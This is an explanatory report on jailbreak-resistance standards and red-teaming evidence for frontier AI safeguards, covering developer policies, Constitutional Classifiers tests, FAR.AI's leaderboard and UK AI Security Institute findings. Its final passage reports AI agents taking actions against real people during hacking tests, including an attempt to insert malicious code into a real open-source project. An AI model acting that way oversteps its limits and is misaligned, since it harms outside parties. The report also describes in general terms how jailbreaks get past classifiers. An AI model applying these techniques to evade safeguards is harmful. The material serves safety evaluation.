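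Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, partly addresses this. Under it, Anthropic assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and commits to acknowledging significant risks even when its own contribution to them is small. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies on the argument that it contributes little, it must describe its competitors' abilities and safeguards, explain how they affected its decision, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. These rules make a gradual increase in risk easier to notice, but they don't set a maximum.

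OpenAI has a comparable exception. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. How strict that condition is depends largely on whether OpenAI counts the competitor's release as part of the existing risk. If it does, it can weaken its own safeguards and still find that it has added little risk.

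Developers sometimes use their own earlier safeguards as the baseline. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as robust as those on Fable 5.1, although the newer safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. Even if that is right, equal robustness doesn't mean equal risk when the newer model is more capable, because an attacker who spends the same time on a jailbreak gets more useful help from the model.

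### The UK AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute, which has tested the safeguards of several frontier models, describes in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* how a developer can work from a requirement to a decision. The Institute designed the process to suit different kinds of threat.

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve. It can start from a rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, and turn it into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. The Institute also recommends naming the attackers and the assumptions.
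2. The developer lists its safeguards. Some, such as classifiers, stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful help. Others, such as account bans, keep attackers out. Maintenance measures, such as rapid response, keep the rest effective over time. The process does not cover protection against theft of the weights.
3. The developer gathers evidence. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single parts, tests on existing sets of requests, and automated attacks by other AI systems. The Institute wants third parties either to collect some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has collected.
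4. The developer plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were good enough at release.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. The Institute sees value in having outsiders criticise this document and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

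A developer who sets the requirement before seeing any test results can't adjust it to fit them. Anthropic adopted the wording of its ASL-3 standard before its 2025 report, but it explained how it interpreted that wording in the report, alongside the test results. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the report whether the company settled on "significant obstacles" before or after it knew how well the classifiers had performed.

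Under the five steps, the developer chooses how robust the safeguards must be. Taken literally, a requirement to "prevent" cyberattacks would be the 100% standard that Anthropic rejected, and probably no public model could meet it. Developers will have to set a less absolute requirement, for example that novices must not get sustained help within a certain number of hours. Reviewers then have something definite to check, but they still need to ask whether the requirement is strict enough.

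### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's commitments became less absolute in 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed in the policy's first version to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

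Since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The table lists the parts of version 3.4 that concern jailbreaks.

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
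|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, with red-teaming and bounties | A strong case that safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking" |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak models reliably |
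| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Internal red-teaming that finds jailbreaks better than all its bounty hunters together | The same, for all users, including those whom leading states support |

Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to any of the recommendations, though it expects to meet the one in the first row continuously. The policy also includes no test for deciding whether new classifiers are as robust as the first ones, and its table has no row for cyberattacks. It therefore sets no specific level of jailbreak resistance for Fable's cyber classifiers.

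The third row has recently become relevant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI research. Anthropic based this on the progress it expects from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic therefore now recommends that developers in its position resist even state-backed jailbreakers, but its own plan is mainly to get better at finding jailbreaks.

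According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached a version of that red-teaming goal on 6 October, for classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. This is useful because a developer can't repair weaknesses it hasn't found. But a company could have an excellent red team and still have safeguards that the team regularly breaks.

Anthropic would have to do more in some cases. If it had a model past this threshold and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If every competitor with such a model could make that argument, Anthropic would have to match their overall protection. These promises could raise industry standards, but they don't apply when companies have similarly capable models and one of them has weak safeguards, which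 is when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model with "Critical" capability, this requirement also applies during development. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimized" means in practice. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the misuse safeguards.

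That criticism is fair as far as the phrase itself goes, since "sufficiently" leaves open the very question a safety case has to settle. The wording may change, because OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, refers to enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is closer to a limit on harm than most other companies' wording, but it gives no figure and no baseline for the additional harm. The threshold also marks when a model becomes dangerous without specifying how well safeguards must then work. Shah and colleagues at the company want red teams to look for false assumptions behind the safeguards, but they don't specify what result would count as passing.

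European law also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the models' life. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it will do this. METR wrote its sample policy mainly to fit that chapter. The imaginary developer in the policy releases a model only when it finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the developer is. It also gives outside evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards and reassesses its most capable models at least every six months.

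Exceptions apply when a model counts as "similarly safe or safer". A developer that uses them should compare each model with the same reference model, since small differences can add up if it compares each model only with the previous one.

METR notes that the Code does not prescribe the risk tiers in METR's sample policy or the safeguards attached to them, so developers can choose others. METR also doesn't believe that its sample policy would reduce risks to acceptable levels. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The passage METR quotes from the California law requires a large developer to describe how it approaches incorporating standards and industry best practice into its framework. This requirement makes the developer's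 approach easier to criticise, but does not by itself set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks.

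## What does red-teaming show about how hard safeguards are to break?

Most of a developer's evidence about jailbreaks comes from red-teaming, whichever standard it adopts. Anthropic has published results from several red-teaming exercises, all of which tested classifiers meant to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### How to design an exercise

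A weak red team makes safeguards look stronger than they are, so Clymer and colleagues designed the red-teaming exercise in their 2025 safety case to err mostly toward overestimating the risk.

Experts on the threat first write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. Testers then try to get each piece of information from the safeguarded model. They can reword a request, split it into parts or start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Testers can also use anything a real attacker could, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will.

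The testers should be more skilled than the expected attackers and have good reasons to try hard. Clymer and colleagues combine contractors hired for their record of breaking safeguards with members of the public who earn a bounty for each success. The contractors get a wage plus a bonus for raising the risk estimate, and the developer drops those who do much worse than their peers. No tester should own shares in the developer, because shareholders gain when the model is released. The expected attacker in this safety case is a novice, so a team that meets these conditions could still be weaker than one a government would employ.

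The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Without that comparison, a tester could get credit for a vague or wrong answer. In the most realistic version of the test, testers don't know the right answer and are penalized for each wrong submission, much as a novice loses time by following bad instructions. Clymer and colleagues choose an easier version with no penalty, in which testers can submit an answer every five minutes and learn its score. This probably makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger.

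The developer also records how long each tester takes, to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Account bans would repeatedly interrupt the testers' work, so Clymer and colleagues don't enforce them in the main test. Instead, they tell testers when they would have been banned and add the time needed to get a new account to the recorded time.

### Anthropic's first study

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype with one classifier for requests and another for answers. They trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and forbidden. They added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques to the examples.

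Of 800 applicants, 405 were invited to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers. An estimated 183 took an active part, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The testers tried to get the model to answer ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An answer passed if it contained at least half the detail that the unguarded model gave. In two months, nobody submitted a jailbreak that produced passing answers to all ten questions.

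Sharma and colleagues' average estimate of the total red-teaming effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which they summarise as "over 3,000". They divided their usage logs into blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each tester was active. They chose the block length by comparing the logs with the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey, and they warn that the testers may have overstated those hours.

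The finding of no universal jailbreak also depends on a strict definition of success. Nine reports passed more than six of the ten questions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. He is right if an attacker needs only a few answers. An attacker who needs many may still have enough with seven of the ten if the other three are in textbooks.

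Sharma and colleagues found that the testers behind the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grading. Some asked broader, harmless questions whose answers happened to contain the right keywords, and others got very long answers that scored points for their length. Many of these answers would have helped an attacker much less than their scores suggest. This makes the nine reports less worrying, but testers also spent some of the 3,000 hours exploiting the grading, and we learn little about the safeguards from those hours.

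The questions also differed greatly in difficulty. More than 30 reports had a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four had one to the hardest. A developer could therefore make its safeguards look strong or weak by choosing different questions, which is why Clymer and colleagues want threat experts to write them.

One report did seem to pass all ten questions. The researchers then found that a programming error had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier flagged an answer. They attributed the success to this error and did not count it against the classifiers. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic says it treats jailbreaks caused by such failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. That rule is better for a safety case because an attacker benefits whatever the cause.

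The prototype's more basic problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it to customers. The study shows that very cautious classifiers can withstand a couple of hundred testers for two months, but classifiers that refuse few enough ordinary requests to be usable might not do as well.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded model. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. They spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, according to Anthropic's 2025 blog post *Constitutional Classifiers*.

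339 people passed the first question. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because that participant had to change the technique for some questions and feed in parts of the answer for the last one. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but not with one technique that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. A safety case should arguably count all four, since an attacker wants the answers and doesn't care whether one technique produced them.

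The four people each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even someone who had already passed seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so these jailbreaks did not disable the safeguards entirely.

The average of 50 hours covers only the people who passed all eight questions, and together they account for about 200 of the 3,700 hours spent. Counting everyone's effort, participants spent roughly 925 hours for each person who passed. The contest also ended after a week, so the average excludes anyone who would have needed longer. It therefore underestimates the effort required of an attacker who doesn't know in advance whether they will succeed. For a developer who wants to know how soon someone will succeed when hundreds are trying, the relevant figure is the six days it took for the first person to pass.

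Hourly pay also depends on whether unsuccessful testers are counted. Anthropic calculates that its later maximum bounty of $26,000 comes to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours, but most testers never find one. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for the challenge, or about $15 for each hour that participants spent, compared with about $20 in the first study. Some people take part out of curiosity or for the reputation, but experts with better-paid work may well have stayed away.

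The challenge was easier than a real attack because Anthropic gave participants a grader's feedback and left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses those people found. The grader made few mistakes. Anthropic estimates that regrading the submissions after fixing the problems it found would have changed 0.26% of the results.

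### How much a jailbreak reduces the quality of answers

A jailbreak may get past the safeguards but still give the attacker poor answers. To measure this, Anthropic compared the scores of passing answers in the public challenge with the unguarded model's scores. A grader gave points for details that the unguarded model often included, such as a temperature or a type of protocol. The last column below is calculated from Anthropic's figures.

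| Question | Score needed to pass | Average score of passing jailbreaks | Average score of the unguarded model | Jailbreak as share of unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 69% |

On most questions, the jailbreaks scored between 59% and 75% as high as the unguarded model. On question 2 they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model, although Anthropic describes the unguarded score as consistently much higher.

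The scores in the table are a lower bound on how much detail participants could have got. Anthropic explains that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they had no reason to improve it. The scores fit this explanation, because on six of the eight questions the average is within 0.2 points of the pass mark. Participants might have reached a higher mark with a little more work.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured the loss more directly. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, both normally and through two jailbreak techniques that break up the request and disguise the answer. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak, 49% with one technique and 32.3% with the other. The last result is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.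 Handling the disguise seems to take up much of the model's ability.

The gap between the two techniques matters more for a safety case than the average loss of ability. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably find techniques that preserve more of the model's ability. An attacker can also try several techniques and keep the one that reduces the model's ability least.

Anthropic has also tested whether a real jailbreak helps novices. It gave 24 people with a scientific education but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. A third had only the internet, a third had an unguarded model, and a third had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. People with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others, while those with the jailbreak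 did about as well as those with only the internet.

The trial is better evidence than rubric scores because it measures what people managed to do with the answers. But with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Technical problems at the start also disrupted the jailbreak group, though Anthropic gave them an extra day and checked that the tool worked. The trial tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others would reduce the model's usefulness as much.

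### Tests on known attacks

Human red-teaming is slow, so developers also run large numbers of known attacks automatically. These tests show that classifiers add protection. To test an improved version of their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues built thousands of synthetic jailbreaks from techniques they had kept out of its training data. Claude blocked 14% of them with refusal training alone and over 95% with the classifiers.

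Before activating its stronger safeguards in May 2025, Anthropic ran similar tests on the classifiers it planned to release. It applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. It also tested the classifiers on successful attacks from its earlier bounty programme. They blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system that had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming, so about a quarter as many got through.

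These percentages describe attacks that people had already invented. A test like this counts every attack equally, but a real attacker who finds one that works will keep using it. If 0.3% of 10,000 examples got through, about 30 succeeded, and a technique behind one of them might work on other questions too. Attackers also design new techniques for the specific system they are attacking. The bounty attacks were aimed at an older system, so nobody in this test was trying to exploit the new classifiers' particular weaknesses.

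A developer can also train on the techniques it uses for testing, either directly or by adjusting the classifiers until the test results improve. Keeping some techniques out of the training data helps, but these are still techniques the researchers already know. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, where a system does well on the test and worse elsewhere, and they recommend regular human red-teaming as well.

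Automated tests are useful for comparing versions and for noticing when an update has broken something. They can also reveal a weak classifier quickly, because one that fails against old attacks is unlikely to stop new ones. But a good result can't establish an upper limit on how often new attacks will succeed.

In Anthropic's own red-teaming before the release, testers found several methods that extracted information the classifiers should have blocked, despite the high automated scores. Anthropic says that most of the answers were much worse than an unguarded model's, and that it had effective fixes for all the methods.

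### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues learned of two weaknesses in the first classifiers from further testing. Attackers could split a harmful question into scattered pieces that got past the input classifier, and the model would then put the question back together. They could also have the model answer in code words or riddles, which looked innocent to an output classifier that couldn't see the question.

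The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that needs less compute in front, so that the exchange classifier had to check only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute because the model produces these numbers anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the answer.

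The probe also seems to make different mistakes from a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on past jailbreak attempts and found that the probe agreed with the larger classifier less than another separate classifier did. An attack that misleads either the probe or the larger classifier is therefore less likely to mislead both.

Red-teamers attacked all four versions. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives. The universal jailbreaks in the table got the model to answer all eight.

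| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk per million queries | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 in the bounty programme | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

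Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover. Anthropic says this version adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the improved classifiers of 2025.

Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. But the first-generation design refused 0.073% of traffic in the new comparison, which makes the reduction about a third. Two of the intermediate versions refused less traffic than the final one.

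The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the ranking suggests, because testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. If the final version were no better than the first-generation design, testers would on average have found 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming each query had an equal and independent chance of success. The difference between the final version and the one with two classifiers in sequence could easily be luck. Anthropic also changed the exercise for the last two versions. It raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, replaced four of the questions and paid extra for more detailed answers. These changes should have made testers more effective, so they may hide some of the improvement.

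In the bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, despite 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who based a safety case only on the bounty results would have concluded that no such jailbreak was known, when the experts had found several. This is a reason to have outside bodies test safeguards.

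### What finding nothing proves

A developer can turn a result of "none found" into an upper limit. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The chance that they find none in $T$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, testers would have found at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time. Solving for the rate gives

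$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

For the first study's 3,000 hours, the upper limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Using the average estimate of 4,720 hours lowers it to about 0.6 per 1,000 hours. For the final 2026 system, the limit is higher, at about 1.7, only because the testers spent fewer hours on it.

Whether that is reassuring depends on how many hours attackers spend. If people around the world spend 100,000 hours a month trying to jailbreak a popular model (for instance, 10,000 people spending ten hours each), then at a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, they would find about 100 a month. The real number could be far lower, even zero, and many of the jailbreaks might use the same technique, but the study's results don't rule out 100.

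To lower the limit to one jailbreak found per month, the developer would need 300,000 hours of red-teaming without a success, 100 times the effort of the first study. At the roughly $20 an hour that Anthropic paid in that study, this would cost about $6 million, and the developer would have to start again if red-teamers found a single jailbreak. Red-teaming before release can therefore show that jailbreaks are hard for one person to find, but it can hardly show that a large public won't find any. To support the second claim, a developer also has to rely on measures such as monitoring and retraining on reported jailbreaks.

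The calculation assumes that testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate, but people learn as they go. In the public challenge, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. If the 3,700 hours were spread evenly over the week, about 2,640 of them fell in those five days, and the formula would have given an upper limit of 1.1 such successes per 1,000 hours. Four people succeeded in the remaining 1,060 hours, a rate of 3.8 per 1,000. The cash prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day may have contributed to the increase. The time needed to pass all eight questions may also have contributed, because it was at least 33 hours, which makes early successes unlikely.

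For the same reason, 3,000 hours of testing by many people are not equivalent to the same number of hours by a few. Active testers in the first study averaged about 26 hours each, less than the fastest successful participant needed in the later challenge. Some testers will have worked much longer, but an attacker willing to spend several hundred hours may succeed where a large group of casual testers fails.

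Attackers also adapt to what they learn about a system. When Anthropic wrote its 2025 report, few companies protected their models with classifiers of this kind, so jailbreakers had little practice against them. Anthropic expected jailbreakers to develop better techniques and defenders to improve too. An attacker today can read about techniques that worked in earlier exercises and use a program to try thousands of variations in the time a tester in 2025 needed for a few. An attacker may therefore achieve much more in an hour in 2026 than a tester did in an hour of the first study.

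A limit also applies only to the system tested. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers it released in 2025 might be less robust than those in the earlier exercises, because they were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests. Later experiments suggest that looser settings do make a difference. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the first-generation design at a refusal rate that customers would accept, red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours on average. The settings may not fully explain this result, since the testers could also earn more than in the first study. But nobody could have predicted it from the tests of the prototype, which found no universal jailbreaks.

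A novice would probably need longer than the testers did, because the testers knew how the system worked, got feedback on their answers and had little reason to fear a ban. Nobody has measured whether these advantages outweigh those of a more persistent or better-equipped attacker. A cautious developer would therefore apply the limit only to people like its testers and to the exact version they attacked, and would start counting hours again after any major change to the classifiers.

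## How well do deployed safeguards hold up against outside testers?

Two outside bodies tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 and got opposite results. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the model's launch in July. The week after the launch, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks and found no universal jailbreak. The results can both be correct, because FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance, while the Institute's experts could adapt theirs to how the safeguards responded.

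### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The testers had the same access as any API customer.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the researchers collected 67 readily available techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All the attacks were "static", meaning testers didn't revise them after seeing how the model responded.

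FAR.AI tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half were for technical details with little or no innocent use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful aim openly. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then tried the promising ones on 24 more, and used all 72 only for those that passed both rounds. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

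The first two columns of figures below show how many combinations were universal in at least one domain. The others show the estimated API fees an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would pay to find such a combination by random search.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
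| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

An attacker who doesn't mind which domain the jailbreak works in would spend about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experience helps a great deal, since 77% of the red-teamer's 500 combinations were universal in some domain on Grok and 46% were on Gemini. Someone with similar experience could therefore expect to succeed within the first few tries.

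FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), combines the counts from the two searches to report 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok. Many of the combinations share techniques, so the total overstates the number of separate weaknesses, although an attacker needs only one working jailbreak. FAR.AI's own cost estimate allows for near-duplicates.

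The $14,200 is only a lower bound on the cost of breaking the two stronger models by random search. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, the 95% upper limit on the share that would work is about 0.3%, so there could still be 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. A model with a zero in the table may also have given harmful answers, because a combination that worked on 70% of requests would not count.

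### A minimum standard

FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of these kinds reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that have been described publicly and that several developers already use.

Failing this test should count heavily against a safety case, because it means that an attacker can get sustained help with few resources and the developer can't claim that nobody knows how to do better. Passing is much weaker evidence in a safety case's favour, and FAR.AI describes the standard as a minimum that doesn't guarantee security. Developers could also overfit to these techniques, though FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

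Since all 360 requests are harmful, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests. It combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. Such results would be useful for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the model's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but can also get in the way of harmless users.

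### What a static test leaves out

FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them against every request would cost too much. It notes that these attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows how much more often adaptive attacks can succeed than static ones. About 50,000 attempts with one family of static attacks produced 17 harmful answers from Fable 5 (0.04%) and 80 from Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%). The strongest adaptive method succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts on those two models and Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. These rates are for single attempts, so they don't show whether any technique was universal. But a developer who had seen only the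 static results would have badly underestimated how often adaptive attacks succeed.

FAR.AI also tested only chat. In cybersecurity, much of the danger comes from agents that work on a task over hundreds of steps, and a jailbreak has to keep working throughout. A chat test could therefore make a model's safeguards look weaker than they are for such tasks. It could also miss dangerous behaviour that appears only when the model has tools.

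The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. A safety case for a current model shouldn't assume that jailbreaks make answers less accurate and therefore less harmful. Jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 noticeably less accurate in Anthropic's tests, but FAR.AI cites newer research which found that this loss disappears as models become more capable. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, with blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark without a jailbreak and 83.0% under the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found.

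### The UK AI Security Institute's experts

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its experts adapt their attacks to each system. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that finding them took its experts longer than before for certain models and categories of misuse.

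According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. This progress would stop many people who are merely curious. But several hours is little time for an attacker who has weeks and either matches the testers' skill or can buy the jailbreak from someone who does.

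The increase was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the Institute, says that his team needs about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some providers and about five hours for those from others. Some kinds of request take only about ten minutes, because companies have concentrated their safeguards on a subset of requests. A developer can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards against one kind of misuse even if users can easily jailbreak the same model for another.

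In spring 2026, the Institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. At a hypothetical $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, well below FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 for models on which its search found nothing. That bound applies to people who search the way FAR.AI did, and an expert can find a cheaper way.

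The Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI changed the safeguards. The testers had what OpenAI calls "grey box" access, which gave them information a real attacker would not have. They could read the exact policy the safeguards enforced and the reasoning of the AI monitor that applied it, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

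In every round, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

The Institute found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI considers these more important to prevent than narrow ones, because serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns.

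OpenAI replies that before launch it worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks the Institute reported. It also thinks any model is likely to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. But the Institute expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI's fixes make the known jailbreaks useless to anyone who obtains them, but may not add much to the time an expert needs to find a new one.

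OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations, which started work on 3 June and had similar access to the internals of the safeguards. OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything they found. It also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best of these solved 10% of benchmark tasks with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The Institute still found jailbreaks despite both efforts.

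It is unclear how much the Institute's special access helped. If it shortened the work from weeks to hours, real attackers might still need weeks to evade OpenAI's safeguards. A developer could measure the effect by giving a second, equally skilled team only ordinary access and comparing how long each team took.

### The August 2026 findings

In August 2026, the Institute published other findings involving GPT-5.6 Sol that readers could easily mistake for a failure of its safeguards. During tests of hacking ability, AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the Institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

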